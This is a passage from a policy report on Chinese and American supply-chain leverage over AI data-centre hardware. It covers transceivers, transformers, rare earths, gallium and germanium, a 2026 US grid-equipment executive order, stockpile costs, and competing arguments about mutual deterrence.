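The FCC also considered a ban on new Chinese optical transceivers, which would have affected AI companies much more directly. Chinese companies shipped about two-thirds of the world's optical transceivers in 2025 and earned about 60% of the revenue from those used in data communication, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by the South Korean news site iNews24 (Kwon 2026, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*). *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale 2026) puts China's share of the world market at 56%.

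These are mostly shares for Chinese companies, not for factories in China. InnoLight, for example, also has plants in Thailand. That would complicate an embargo by Beijing, which would have to stop the Thai plants from shipping or cut off the parts they get from China. An American ban on Chinese suppliers could cover plants in both countries.

Counterpoint warned in August that the costs of a ban would fall on American cloud companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*). China's Foreign Ministry also objected to the plan. In September the FCC completed its new rules on equipment approval and left out optical transceivers (Lee and Cheng, 2026, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*).

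The FCC's reasons are not clear from these accounts. Kwon notes that demand was growing fast and that buyers could not have replaced the Chinese suppliers quickly, which would have been a good reason to hold back. If that was the reason, American dependence on Chinese equipment changed American policy without Beijing restricting anything. But the effect was defensive, since it protected Chinese sales and won China no concession on chips.

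Chinese transceiver makers still buy many of their most advanced optical and electronic parts from foreign companies, and Kwon warns that these parts could run short. If China stopped selling transceivers to American cloud companies, the US government could try to block the supply of the lasers and signal-processing chips that go into them.

### The executive order of 26 August 2026

President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, the network of power stations and high-voltage lines that supplies local grids. His order, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), sets up a procedure for imposing bans, though news reports often called the order itself a ban.

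It prohibits buying, importing, transferring or installing foreign-produced equipment only where the Secretary of Energy has made two findings. First, the equipment, or a critical component, software or service that goes with it, must come from someone under the ownership, control or jurisdiction of a "Covered Foreign Entity". Second, the transaction must pose an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorised access, supply disruption or catastrophic effects on infrastructure or the economy, or another unacceptable risk to national security.

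The order covers China without naming it, because it applies to governments under an American arms embargo. The Secretary can add other governments.

The order's equipment list includes substation transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers, grid-connected inverters, battery storage, backup generators and UPS systems "supporting critical infrastructure". The order excludes local distribution facilities, unlisted items, and items with broader uses unrelated to its security concerns. It counts transmission lines of 69,000 volts or more as part of the bulk-power system.

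A 300-megawatt data centre has equipment on both sides of this boundary. The transformers in its high-voltage substation are probably covered, while the 120 smaller ones near the server halls probably are not. The batteries inside the building are the hardest to classify. UPS systems are on the list, but the definition begins with items used in the substations, control rooms and power stations of the bulk-power system, and a server hall is none of these. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) nevertheless counts UPS systems among the items in the order that matter most to data-centre projects.

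Suppose a developer in Ohio orders a transformer from a Mexican factory in October 2026, for delivery in spring 2029. Its voltage-adjusting switch comes from a company in Shanghai. The transformer is foreign-produced because it is not made or assembled in the United States. The switch may count as a critical component, and its maker is under Chinese jurisdiction. The purchase remains legal unless the Secretary finds that it poses an undue risk. If that finding came in 2027, the developer could end up with a transformer that it was not allowed to install.

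By contrast, a Chinese-owned factory in Texas would not be making "foreign-produced" equipment at all, even if its control software came from China.

Once the same findings have been made, the department can also require owners to monitor, isolate, disconnect or replace equipment already in service. The Secretary must first consider grid reliability and whether secure replacements exist, and may phase in the requirement. Replacements take more than two years, so this condition should rule out removing transformers quickly. The order also lets the department license transactions and publish a list of approved vendors and equipment.

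The Department of Energy issued a request for information in early September and held a public webinar on 16 September, according to its *CESER Holds Industry Engagement Webinar Covering Recent Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026). It asked which equipment and companies the rules should cover, how to trace components through supply chains and how much American factories could supply. Comments were due around 9 October and the rules are due by about 24 December 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026). Recommendations on federal purchasing, meant to favour American-made equipment, should follow in February 2027.

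A similar order that Trump signed in May 2020 had little effect. On 17 December 2020 the Energy Department prohibited certain purchases from foreign adversaries, effective 16 January 2021, according to the Federal Register's *Notice of Request for Information* (2021). President Biden took office four days after that date. His administration revoked the measure and tried to increase domestic production of transformers, according to T&D World's *Trump Blocks Some Foreign-Made Grid Equipment in US, Citing National Emergency*. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright says in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* that the 2020 order was unclear about what was illegal and that the government never fully implemented it.

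The 2026 version has more time to be implemented, and it covers more software and components. Morgan Lewis' *Bulk Power System Executive Order* (2026) contrasts the federal order, which can restrict the equipment itself, with a Texas law that mainly restricts remote access to the grid by companies from many of the same countries.

### Replies from buyers and sellers

American utilities avoided criticising the order. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned power companies, told Utility Dive that its members would work with the department to keep electricity reliable and affordable. Its members have a lot at stake, since the institute expected the industry to invest $1.1 trillion from 2025 to 2029, nearly as much as the $1.3 trillion it spent in the previous decade.

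Manufacturers wanted to know what the rules would cover. Bridget Bartol of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association said the order updated and expanded the one from 2020, and warned that it could confuse the market. She was especially unsure what it means for a covered foreign entity to have "designed and developed" software. Jones Day's *Federal Actions Banning Foreign Grid Equipment Cause Uncertainty for Energy Infrastructure Projects* (2026) identifies potential delays for utilities and developers, who also have to deal with the FCC's inverter ban.

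A former chief operating officer of Dixie Power, a utility in Utah, told Deseret News that including Mexico and Canada in the restrictions "would be catastrophic", though he did not expect the government to be that careless. Dixie Power buys transformers from General Electric, an American company that assembles some of them in Mexico. Under the order's wording, a transformer would not be banned just because it came from Mexico, but it might be if it contained a Chinese component.

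By November the objections had become more specific. Industry groups supported the aim of securing the grid but argued that the rules should be based on a device's function and capabilities (Trabish 2026, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*). They said restrictions based on geography would miss the point and threaten investment.

Chinese manufacturers said they expected little damage from the order. In China Daily's *Chinese firms unfazed by US grid equipment curbs* (2026), Sieyuan Electric said it earns less than 30% of its revenue abroad, spread over more than 100 countries and regions. Jinpan Technology said its North American business is mainly equipment on the customer's side of the grid, which the order does not cover. TBEA and Mingyang Electric also saw no material disruption. The companies had reason to reassure investors, but Jinpan's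 reading of the order is reasonable. If it is right, some Chinese equipment for data centres will stay on sale whatever the department decides about high-voltage transformers.

The Chinese government's response was also mild. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China opposes "overstretching" national security and asked for fair treatment of all companies, according to Global Times' *China opposes practice of overstretching national security concept* (2026). One Chinese commentator told Chi that the order's drafters left out China's name to avoid giving Beijing a clear target for countermeasures.

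### What a Chinese cut-off would do

Beijing has not used its leverage over this equipment, so any estimate of the impact has to start from how data centres use it. A supply restriction would affect a running site very differently from one under construction.

A running site might have five large power transformers, any four of which can carry the full load. If each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails that year is about 5%. The site can keep running after one failure, but if the replacement takes two and a half years to arrive, there is roughly a 10% chance that a second transformer fails before then. An embargo would therefore increase the risk of losing computing time, but most sites would lose none in the first year.

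A site under construction has no such protection. Suppose its developer ordered equipment from a Chinese factory that promised delivery in twelve months, and Beijing blocked the export six months later. A replacement ordered then, with a wait of two and a half years, would arrive in month 36, two years late. The accelerators meant for the site would lose much of their value in that time, unless the owner could install them elsewhere.

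A supplier with a modest market share can still do harm when other factories are sold out for years. Buyers who lost a tenth of their transformers would normally order from those factories instead, but with the factories fully booked, they could not replace the lost units. AI companies would probably cope better than most, because a transformer is a tiny part of the cost of a data centre and they can outbid a rural utility for the next available one. Housing, factories and grid repairs would then be delayed.

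Batteries and transceivers wear out faster. If lithium backup batteries last ten years, a running site has to replace about a tenth of them each year. A new cluster with 300,000 transceivers needs all of them at once, but if 1% fail each year, keeping it running takes 3,000 replacements a year, which a company could cover from a modest stock.

| Equipment | China's share of world supply | Running site | New site |
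|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | About 60% of capacity | Little effect for years | Up to two or more years late if it relied on a Chinese unit |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 80% or more of cells | Gradual loss of backup | Higher cost, or a switch to lead-acid or Korean and Japanese cells |
| Optical transceivers | About two-thirds of units (Chinese companies) | Spare parts run down | Smaller or slower clusters until other suppliers expand |

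Transceivers come closest to being a chokepoint for AI. AI clusters cannot grow without them, and although American and other non-Chinese companies also make them, those companies would have to more than double their output to replace the Chinese companies worldwide. Transformers do not normally meet the definition of a chokepoint, because so many countries make them, and they come close only while the shortage lasts.

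China would also lose more from an embargo on this equipment than from one on metals, because transceivers are a large and fast-growing business that depends on American cloud companies. InnoLight earns most of its revenue outside China. Transformer makers such as Sieyuan would lose less, since they sell mostly at home, but an embargo would confirm the fears behind the August order and could permanently close the American market to them. So far Beijing has defended these exports, protesting each time Washington has tried to keep them out.

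### Remote sabotage

The order also cites the risk that foreign equipment might contain digital backdoors through which another country could reach it remotely. Unlike an embargo, which affects equipment that has not yet arrived, sabotage would affect equipment already in service, so a transformer's long life offers no protection against it.

The danger varies by device. The core and coils of a transformer contain no software, though its monitoring and voltage controls may. An inverter always runs on software, which many manufacturers can update over the internet. In January 2026 the Energy Department analysed about 30 Chinese-made inverters and found no evidence of malicious communication equipment, according to a Reuters report that Chi cites. In two cases the communication features differed from those in the official documents, but the department judged the differences neither malicious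 nor intentional. It also considered a single compromised inverter unlikely to affect the whole grid.

The analysis of thirty devices does not clear Chinese equipment of suspicion, although Chinese commentators told Chi that it did. The sample is small, and an inverter that is clean now could later receive a harmful update. Testing individual devices also cannot rule out the more serious scenario, in which a manufacturer switches off thousands of inverters at once. Still, the analysis found no sign that anyone had prepared such an attack, and the August order presents no new evidence of one.

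Data centres have their own batteries and generators, so they are better protected than most customers against an attack on the grid. They are more exposed if the compromised device is inside their own power system. As a means of pressure, sabotage is also riskier for China than export licensing. MOFCOM can slow down gallium permits, deny any political motive and speed them up again after a summit. Shutting down part of another country's grid would be an attack, and buyers would quickly start removing Chinese equipment.

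The order treats sabotage and supply disruption as parts of the same threat, but they call for different rules. The industry groups are right that rules against remote access should depend on what a device can do, and a transformer with no network connection could come from anywhere. The risk from a future embargo depends on where equipment is made, whatever its software. A sudden ban would cause the shortage it is supposed to prevent, so the department would do better to phase out Chinese equipment only as other factories become able to replace it.

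## Building supply outside China, 2025 and 2026

By December 2026, companies outside China were refining thousands of tonnes a year of the light rare earths used in magnets, but only a few dozen tonnes of dysprosium and terbium. They had not opened any large new gallium plants. The table lists the main projects, and its last column compares each one with demand or trade, using rough calculations explained below.

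| Project | Planned yearly output | Start | Output so far | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, California: neodymium-praseodymium | – | Running | 1,018 tonnes in the third quarter of 2026 | With Lynas, enough for nearly half of China's magnet exports |
| MP Materials, California: dysprosium and terbium | 200 tonnes | Late 2026 | No commercial output by early November | Twice US imports of all heavy rare earths |
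| Lynas, Malaysia: dysprosium and terbium | – | May 2025 | 62 tonnes in the year to June 2026 | Enough for about 2% of China's magnet exports |
| JS Link, Malaysia: magnets | 3,000 tonnes | Agreed July 2026 | None | About 4% of China's magnet exports |
| Metlen, Greece: gallium | 50 tonnes | 2027 | None | About 7% of 2026 demand outside China |
| Germanium refineries outside China, old and new | 126 tonnes | By 2030 | About 31 tonnes in 2026 | 48% of 2030 demand outside China |

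### Light rare earths and magnets

MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, used to send its ore concentrate to China but has stopped, according to Kitco's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025). It now refines more of the ore itself. Its main product is neodymium-praseodymium oxide (NdPr), the basic ingredient of strong magnets. NdPr output rose from 721 tonnes in the third quarter of 2025 (MP Materials, 2025) to 1,018 tonnes in the same quarter of 2026 (Griffin, *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, 2026). American production of all refined rare-earth compounds and metals rose from 95 tons in 2022 to an estimated 8,900 tons in 2025, according to Johnston.

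The Australian company Lynas is larger than MP. It produced 7,260 tonnes of NdPr over twelve months, adding up the figures in its *Quarterly Report for the Period Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). Together with MP's latest rate, that makes about 11,300 tonnes a year. Strong magnets are about 30% rare earths by weight, so this is enough for about 32,000 tonnes of magnets if none is wasted. China was exporting magnets at a rate of about 70,000 tonnes a year in the summer of 2025.

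Magnet factories are further behind. In late 2025, MP expected its Texas plant to begin commercial production by year-end. MP now expects to ship its first saleable magnets to General Motors in the last quarter of 2026 and to start supplying Apple in 2027. Griffin reports that volumes will stay modest until the second half of 2027, partly because customers will use up existing supplies first. MP plans to start commissioning a second magnet factory in late 2028 and says its capacity is fully contracted.

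In July 2026 Lynas agreed to invest about A$50 million in JS Link, which plans to build a 3,000-tonne magnet factory near Lynas's Malaysian refinery. Lynas will supply both that factory and JS Link's existing one in South Korea until 2038.

### Heavy rare earths

Lynas produced its first dysprosium in May 2025, which made it the first producer of heavy rare earths outside China, according to Argus Media (2025). Its output of dysprosium and terbium over the next four full quarters was 9, 26, 8 and 19 tonnes. In the last of those quarters, variations in the ore lowered the quality of the concentrate and slowed the refineries. Some of the 19 tonnes was unfinished material from the quarter before.

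If all 62 tonnes went into magnets with 4% dysprosium or terbium, they would make about 1,350 tonnes of magnets. That is a week of China's magnet exports, too little to make much difference to carmakers. But 300 new lithography machines a year would need only 12 tonnes of heavy rare earths, even if each machine contained a tonne of such magnets. Lynas could already supply several times that amount, provided toolmakers could outbid the car industry and find a magnet maker outside China.

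MP's new plant in California should eventually produce about 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon-Backed MP Materials to Start Rare Earths Plant in 2026* (2025). For comparison, the United States imported about 100 tonnes of all heavy rare earths in 2025, not counting those inside magnets and other products. The US Defense Department lent MP $150 million for the plant. MP had planned to commission it in mid-2026, and in November it expected commercial production before the end of the year. Its chief operating officer, Michael Rosenthal, said the first circuits were performing as expected but even minor disruptions could cause delays of several weeks.

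None of this adds much to the supply of yttrium, which protects the inside of etching machines. Yttrium makes up about 0.12% of the rare earths in the Mountain Pass ore, according to Johnston's *Yttrium*. The mine produced 51,000 tons of rare earths in concentrate in 2025, so it could yield at most about 60 tons of yttrium, a fifth of what American companies used that year. Lynas expects to start producing yttrium in early 2028.

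Until then, buyers depend on Chinese exporters, who may not ship even with a licence. Crux Investor's *Critical Minerals Risk Shifts From Export Licenses to Project Funding* (2026) cites a Reuters report that some Chinese suppliers with valid licences have refused to ship rare earths to the United States since August 2026. New sanctions from Beijing that month had made them unwilling to undergo the audits that Western buyers require.

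### Gallium and germanium

The Greek company Metlen plans to recover gallium at its alumina refinery on the Gulf of Corinth. Production should begin in 2027 and reach 50 tonnes a year by 2028, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026). That is more than five times the 9 tonnes of primary gallium that countries outside China produced in 2025. Russia produced 6 of those 9 tonnes.

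American projects are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 the Defense Department awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that would recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste. The U.S. Geological Survey also lists announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan and South Korea. Hart and Funaiole do not expect the plants Washington has funded to reach full capacity before mid-2027.

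S&P Global expects producers outside China to be able to supply about 20 tonnes of gallium at the end of 2026, 678 tonnes less than demand. The estimate appears in 观察者网's *价格涨近10倍，西方折腾三年还绕不开中国* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters reporting. For germanium, S&P puts output outside China at 31 tonnes and the shortfall at 177 tonnes.

The gallium shortfall probably overstates factories' shortage of raw metal. Even in the rush before licensing began in 2023, China's gallium exports ran at an annual rate of only 91 tonnes. Demand of almost 700 tonnes outside China makes sense only if it includes recycled metal or the gallium inside wafers, magnets and other goods. A domestic shortage of raw gallium matters less if buyers can still import finished wafers.

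For germanium, new projects in Canada, South Korea and the United States could raise refining capacity outside China to 126 tonnes by 2030. Even that would cover only about 48% of expected demand. Replacing germanium is slow. Jessica DeGroote Nelson of the American lens maker Edmund Optics said that germanium has no one-for-one substitute, so switching to another material means redesigning the product.

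### Why high prices do not attract enough investors

With gallium at $1,850 a kilogram outside China, 50 tonnes a year would sell for $92.5 million. In spring 2026 the price inside China was about a fifth of that, or $370. If Beijing approved enough exports to lower the outside price to that level, the same 50 tonnes would sell for $18.5 million. A plant that cost $25 million a year to run (an invented figure) would go from a large profit to a loss.

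Chinese producers have plenty of idle capacity, so MOFCOM could cause this by approving more of the export licences that American negotiators have been asking for since 2025, even if no producer sold below cost. Investors who remember Molycorp's bankruptcy therefore have to worry about a summit that eases licensing as well as a deliberate price war.

Customers face a similar risk. A laser maker that signs a ten-year contract with Metlen could end up paying several times more than a competitor that waited for Chinese gallium to return. Metlen's executive chair, Evangelos Mytilineos, told the Financial Times that European companies had been reluctant to sign long-term agreements. American and Japanese buyers were keener, and an unnamed American technology company has bought about a quarter of the planned output.

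This is why CSIS argues that market forces alone are unlikely to break China's gallium monopoly, although the investment required is fairly modest.

### Price floors, guaranteed sales and public money

A price floor protects a producer from a fall in prices. The government promises to pay the difference whenever the market price drops below an agreed level:

payment per kilogram = floor − market price

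The Defense Department guarantees MP at least $110 a kilogram for NdPr, according to *Trump's Next Ban*, from the investment newsletter The Markets Daily. The agreement took effect on 1 October 2025. The government pays nothing when the market price is above that floor. For the last quarter of 2026, MP expected to sell about 1,000 tonnes at roughly $100 a kilogram and, given its mix of products, to receive about $8 more per kilogram from the government, or about $8 million in total.

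If the price fell back to its 2025 average of $69, the payment would be about $41 a kilogram, or $41 million a quarter. The floor therefore removes much of China's ability to bankrupt MP by lowering prices, but only while the US government keeps paying. It also gives MP an advantage over competitors without one. MP's chief executive, Jim Litinsky, told investors that most rival projects "simply will not work at virtually any price". He has an obvious interest in that view, but he is also a supporter of the industry, and even he expects little from high prices alone.

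A purchase guarantee commits a customer to buy a set quantity. This ensures that a new plant can sell its output, but if the contract price follows the market, the owner still loses money when the market falls. Metlen's sale of a quarter of its gallium is a private purchase guarantee, and a government can sign the same kind of contract to supply its armed forces or a national reserve.

Loans and equity stakes help pay for building the plant. If the owner of a $300 million refinery borrowed the whole sum at 6%, it would owe $18 million a year in interest regardless of the gallium price. That is almost all the revenue a 50-tonne plant would earn at the Chinese price. If a government instead bought $150 million of shares, the interest would fall to $9 million, and the government would receive part of any profit. The Pentagon took a stake in MP in 2025. The European Investment Bank chose to lend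 Metlen €90 million towards a €295.5 million investment that also covers bauxite and alumina.

A government stockpile gives users time during a cut-off, and it supports new producers if the government buys from them. The Pentagon's plan for the 2025 fiscal year allowed purchases of up to 300 tons of NdPr oxide and 450 tons of magnet material. MP now produces that much oxide in less than a month. The plan also allowed sales of up to 5 tonnes of germanium, Tolcin notes. That fiscal year began two months before China banned germanium sales to the United States.

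Washington has since launched Project Vault, a $12 billion programme to stockpile strategic minerals.

### What a year's stock would cost

American companies reported using 19,000 kilograms of gallium in 2025. At the April 2026 price outside China, a year's supply would cost

19,000 × $1,850 ≈ $35 million

which is 0.3% of Project Vault's budget. Yttrium, which the U.S. Geological Survey counts as a heavy rare earth, gives a very different result. The United States used about 300 tonnes of it in 2025, and by November 2026 the oxide cost about $1,150 a kilogram in Europe:

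300,000 × $1,150 = $345 million

| One year of US consumption | Gallium | Yttrium |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 19 tonnes | 300 tonnes |
| Cost at the price outside China | $35 million | $345 million |
| Cost at the price in China | $7 million | $2.7 million |

The yttrium price in China is the 2025 average. A government that bought a stockpile before the April 2025 controls would have paid a few million dollars. The same stockpile now costs more than a hundred times as much. Prices were low because nobody expected a shortage, and for the same reason few officials would have requested money for a stockpile.

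The gallium total is out of date. By September 2026, the price of gallium outside China was nine to ten times its level when the 2023 controls began, according to 观察者网's account of the Reuters report. That suggests a price of around $2,500 a kilogram and a total of nearly $50 million.

Purity also raises the cost. Chip materials need gallium at least 99.9999% pure, and SMM's *High-Purity Gallium Prices Surge in Europe* (2026) put the European price of that grade at about $2,350 in May. Lower grades are cheaper, but only a few companies can refine them further, and they would need enough spare capacity during a crisis.

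The material must also be in a form that factories can use. A laser maker buys gallium arsenide wafers, and a company that coats etching machines needs yttrium oxide powder with particles of the right size. Neither could use a stockpile of metal until someone had processed it. Gallium melts at about 30°C and damages aluminium, so it needs suitable containers and a cool building.

For AI hardware, the quantity is the weakest part of the calculation, because the 19 tonnes leave out gallium in imported components. CSIS's upper estimate with those components included is 200 tonnes, which would cost $370 million at $1,850 a kilogram. Many of the components come from Japan and Taiwan, so a US stockpile would protect data centres only if Washington shared it with their foreign suppliers or those countries built their own. The yttrium figure is weak for a different reason, which is that the shortage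 had already reduced consumption in 2025, from about 500 tonnes the year before.

A government that tried to buy either stock now would make the shortage worse. Nineteen tonnes is twice the yearly primary gallium production outside China, so the government would take metal that factories need and drive up the price. Hart and Funaiole make this objection to Project Vault. American gallium users held only 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, about nine weeks of consumption. Project Vault could partly avoid this problem by signing contracts now for metal from plants that open in 2027 or 2028, which would also give those plants a guaranteed customer.

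### Agreements between allies

The largest recent agreement on these materials is between the United States and Australia. In April 2026 the two governments committed more than $3.5 billion to critical-mineral projects, including some for gallium and germanium, nearly double what they had first agreed in 2025. Many of the new Western projects are at an early stage, so the agreement has so far produced financing but no significant supply of either metal.

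The European Union has given 60 mineral projects, including Metlen's, strategic status, but that status does not provide funding or customers. According to Crux Investor, developers of 23 of them warned in 2026 that their projects were short of money and that some were in immediate danger.

The US government has also financed a mine outside its formal alliances. In November 2025 the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government lender, approved $465 million for a Brazilian mine whose clay is rich in dysprosium and terbium. The mine was already producing mixed concentrate, which still has to be separated into individual elements.

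Lynas is the clearest success of allied investment. Japan began financing the company after the 2010 dispute, and Lynas produced its first dysprosium about fourteen years later. Heavy rare earths were not its first priority for most of that period, so a new project might be faster. Lynas still depends partly on Chinese supply chains. The estimated cost of expanding its heavy rare-earth plant has risen from A$180 million to A$294 million, partly because equipment costs more outside China.

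### When the leverage might fade

Jack Bedder, founder of the consultancy Project Blue, thinks the West could substantially reduce its dependence on China for gallium and germanium within five years. Government support is making some new projects viable. S&P Global expects gallium supply outside China to reach 386 tonnes by 2030 if eight announced projects go to plan. Once a refinery has paid for its recovery equipment, it may keep producing after prices fall, especially if it has a price floor.

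Bedder considers complete independence much less realistic, because Western plants will struggle to match Chinese costs. Reuters calculated from S&P's figures that even with all eight gallium projects running, buyers outside China would still depend on China for about 65% of their supply in 2030. Much of that dependence reflects S&P's forecast that gallium demand will grow by about 12% a year. If demand stayed at its 2026 level, the same plants would cover 55% of it instead of 35%.

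Hamamoto (2026) is more sceptical in *Three years of rare metal controls*. He points out that dependence has barely changed in three years and blames the economics of producing gallium as a by-product. For heavy rare earths, David Merriman, also of Project Blue, told S&P Global that he expected bottlenecks outside China through 2026 and 2027, particularly in yttrium, lutetium, terbium and dysprosium. Wachtmeister warns that while countries wait for new supply, they may have to deter China by other means or make concessions.

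The two camps disagree mainly about how many announced projects will open and whether governments will keep supporting them after a shortage ends, and less about geology. The record favours caution, because MP's magnets are about a year late, Lynas's costs have risen by more than 60%, and investors abandoned the last wave of projects when prices collapsed.

But China's share of supply is a poor guide to its leverage over AI hardware. Makers of lasers, power chips and chipmaking tools need small quantities and can pay more than most other users, so they and the armed forces would probably get much of the first metal from new plants. A few hundred tonnes of gallium could protect them while lamp makers still depended on China. On current schedules, China's leverage over chipmaking tools should weaken first for dysprosium and terbium, where production has begun, and for gallium from about 2028.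 Yttrium will take longer, because Lynas will only be starting production that year and a new plant needs time to reach full output and pass customers' purity tests.

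## Whether Chinese and American leverage offset each other

China's control of metal refining has stopped car factories, and American controls have kept Chinese AI companies short of the best chips. Analysts can agree on those facts and still disagree about which government is constraining the other. Some think each can now deter the other. Others think American control of chips and chipmaking tools will outlast China's control of metals. Still others think Beijing already has a say in American export policy.

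### The case for mutual deterrence

Natalucci and Rebucci (2026), in *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*, apply the Cold War idea of mutually assured destruction to trade, with economic disruption in place of nuclear war. They argue that this can work even if the two countries have unequal power, because China only has to make American pressure costly enough that Washington would rather negotiate.

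Natalucci and Rebucci test whether deterrence is mutual by looking at how governments and companies behaved. If only the United States had real leverage, China would give way or retaliate symbolically, and companies would worry only about American rules. If deterrence were mutual, both governments would escalate and then stand down, but keep their legal powers in place. They find the second pattern in 2025, when each side suspended its autumn measures without repealing them. They also counted how often companies worldwide mentioned export restrictions in calls with investors. Companies mentioned American restrictions far more often than Chinese ones until late 2024, but by the end of 2025 the gap had shrunk to less than ten percentage points.

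This is good evidence that China has leverage, but it is consistent with both mutual deterrence and a Chinese advantage, because in either case China would retaliate and both sides would then pull back. The investor calls show what executives talk about, which may differ from what their companies lose.

Several Chinese scholars also describe a balance. Da Wei writes in *Inflection Point 2025* (An, Da and colleagues, 2025), a Tsinghua University report, that the two countries have reached "mutually assured disruption" and relative parity for the first time since the trade war began in 2018. Wang Congyue calls the result "forced stability" and says both governments were under strain by mid-2025, with inflation and warnings about defence supplies in the United States, and weak demand and pressure on exporters' profits in China. The idea is older than the rare-earth crisis. Christensen (2023)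 argued in *Mutually Assured Disruption* that production spread across Asian and Pacific countries had been a force for peace. US Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke after the Busan summit of an "equilibrium" that both governments would try to maintain, according to Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*.

Natalucci and Rebucci acknowledge that the nuclear comparison is imperfect, because a missile stays just as dangerous after a threat, while buyers threatened with a cut-off start building refineries or chip factories. They therefore expect several years of "unstable stability", which would end if either country escaped its dependence.

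### The case that American controls are stronger

Camba (2026) concludes in *The Burn and the Choke* that America's leverage would last longer than China's if both countries used theirs fully. High metal prices help fund new competitors to Chinese producers, and the basic methods of separating rare earths have been known outside China for decades. Catching up in chips is harder because the best ones keep improving. When Chinese companies buy the older Nvidia chips that Washington allows, they help fund newer ones that they cannot buy. Smuggling fills little of the gap. Camba cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced processors into China in 2024, or 6% to 10% of the country's AI computing capacity, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

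Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks the United States could also hurt China quickly. In an interview for Schneider and Ottinger's *EMERGENCY POD* (2025), McGuire proposed answering the October 2025 rare-earth rules by requiring a licence for every chip of 14 nanometres or below sold to China, including those inside phones and computers. Tencent and Alibaba, which McGuire named as China's two most valuable companies, rely heavily on American technology. In *The Fault Lines in China's Power* (2026), Ratner, a former Pentagon official, criticises Washington for not being ready to exploit China's weaknesses, while Beijing spent years preparing to squeeze the United States.

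Camba expects a rare-earth ban to raise costs for China's own magnet makers, but this part of the argument does not fit the price record. Controlled materials such as gallium and yttrium stayed cheap in China while their prices rose abroad, because restricting exports leaves more metal at home. Camba points to a 40% rise in the Chinese price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in August 2025, but China had not put export controls on neodymium or praseodymium.

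Camba's argument is also about the long run. A government can win several rounds of negotiation with leverage that will be gone in five years, and Camba accepts that Beijing got the Affiliates Rule paused by threatening American industry and defence.

### The case that China has gained the upper hand

Levin (2026), in *America Has Lost Its Leverage Over China*, argues that the Busan agreement broke with long practice. American officials used to discuss security concerns with Beijing without bargaining over the US response. At Busan, Levin writes, China paused its harshest mineral controls, and Washington shelved the Affiliates Rule and agreed not to aim new export controls at Chinese entities. Levin calls this an "effective veto" for Beijing. He considers the exchange lopsided because China set aside one means of pressure, while the United States gave up a tool it had used against military,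 cyber and human-rights abuses.

*Chained to China* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, also concludes that China's hold on supply chains limits American policy choices and is likely to grow if other countries do little about it. After the Shenzhen summit, Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group said China had won "additional strategic space", including an easing of the technology embargo, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Wang thought the United States had gained nothing strategically.

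The Tsinghua scholars claim less for China than Levin does. An Gang writes that "broadly balanced competition" has replaced a long period of American strength and Chinese weakness. Levin wants a tougher American policy and so has reason to stress American losses, though scholars at a state university may also have reasons to sound modest. A better test of their claims is whether Washington stopped writing new controls. Levin was writing in May 2026, and Washington issued the rule on remote computing six months later.

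### The two kinds of leverage compared

The table compares the two countries on the five tests of leverage and three more: how fast a cut-off does harm, how precisely it hits its target, and how much it depends on allies.

| Test | China: metals and magnets | United States: AI chips and chipmaking tools |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 91% of magnet rare-earth refining, 99% of primary gallium | About 90% of chipmaking equipment, together with allies |
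| Substitutes | Few for yttrium coatings and heat-resistant magnets, more for cerium | Slower Chinese chips, smuggled chips, rented computing |
| Time to replace | Gallium from about 2028, yttrium later | 5 to 10 years for EUV machines or chip-design software |
| Enforcement | Strong at China's border, weaker abroad | Strong over large toolmakers and foundries, weaker over resale |
| Supplier's own loss | Small sales now, customers later | Large sales now, customers later |
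| Speed of harm | Weeks for car makers, much slower for chipmakers | Slow for AI, because installed chips keep working |
| Precision | Can single out users, but often hurts other countries and industries | Can be set by chip performance |
| Dependence on allies | Low | High |

China can use its leverage quickly and with little harm to itself, while the products the United States controls take longer to replace. Natalucci and Rebucci think that even a meaningful degree of independence from China in mineral processing is at least five years away, so the American advantage in replacement time is smaller than people often suggest.

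It is harder to judge which country can target its controls more precisely. American rules can ban one chip and allow a slightly slower one, as they did with Nvidia's H20. MOFCOM can also use its licences to choose between customers. But metal is easy to resell, so keeping it from American buyers has meant restricting supplies to Japan and Germany too.

American controls on chipmaking also depend on other governments. The most important machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, which relies on two German companies, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. The controls would be much weaker if the Dutch or German government stopped cooperating. China can hold back shipments at its own ports without another government's help.

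China has leverage over the chip industry beyond metals. Natalucci and Rebucci point out that it is one of the largest centres for packaging and testing chips, and that it makes many of the older types that cars and appliances need. China used this leverage in 2025 when it blocked Nexperia exports. Advanced accelerators depend much less on these Chinese plants, so a cut-off would again hurt car makers first.

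### China's progress in replacing foreign chips and tools

The replacement time in the table covers only the hardest products. *Trump lashes China over trade controls* (University of Technology Sydney, 2025) reports that China makes more of its own tools and software than it did ten years ago, and that its chips are good enough for cars, factories and gadgets. SMIC's 7-nanometre processors and CXMT's growing sales of ordinary memory are further signs of progress. Chinese AI companies still lack a large domestic supply of leading processors and the high-bandwidth memory to go with them.

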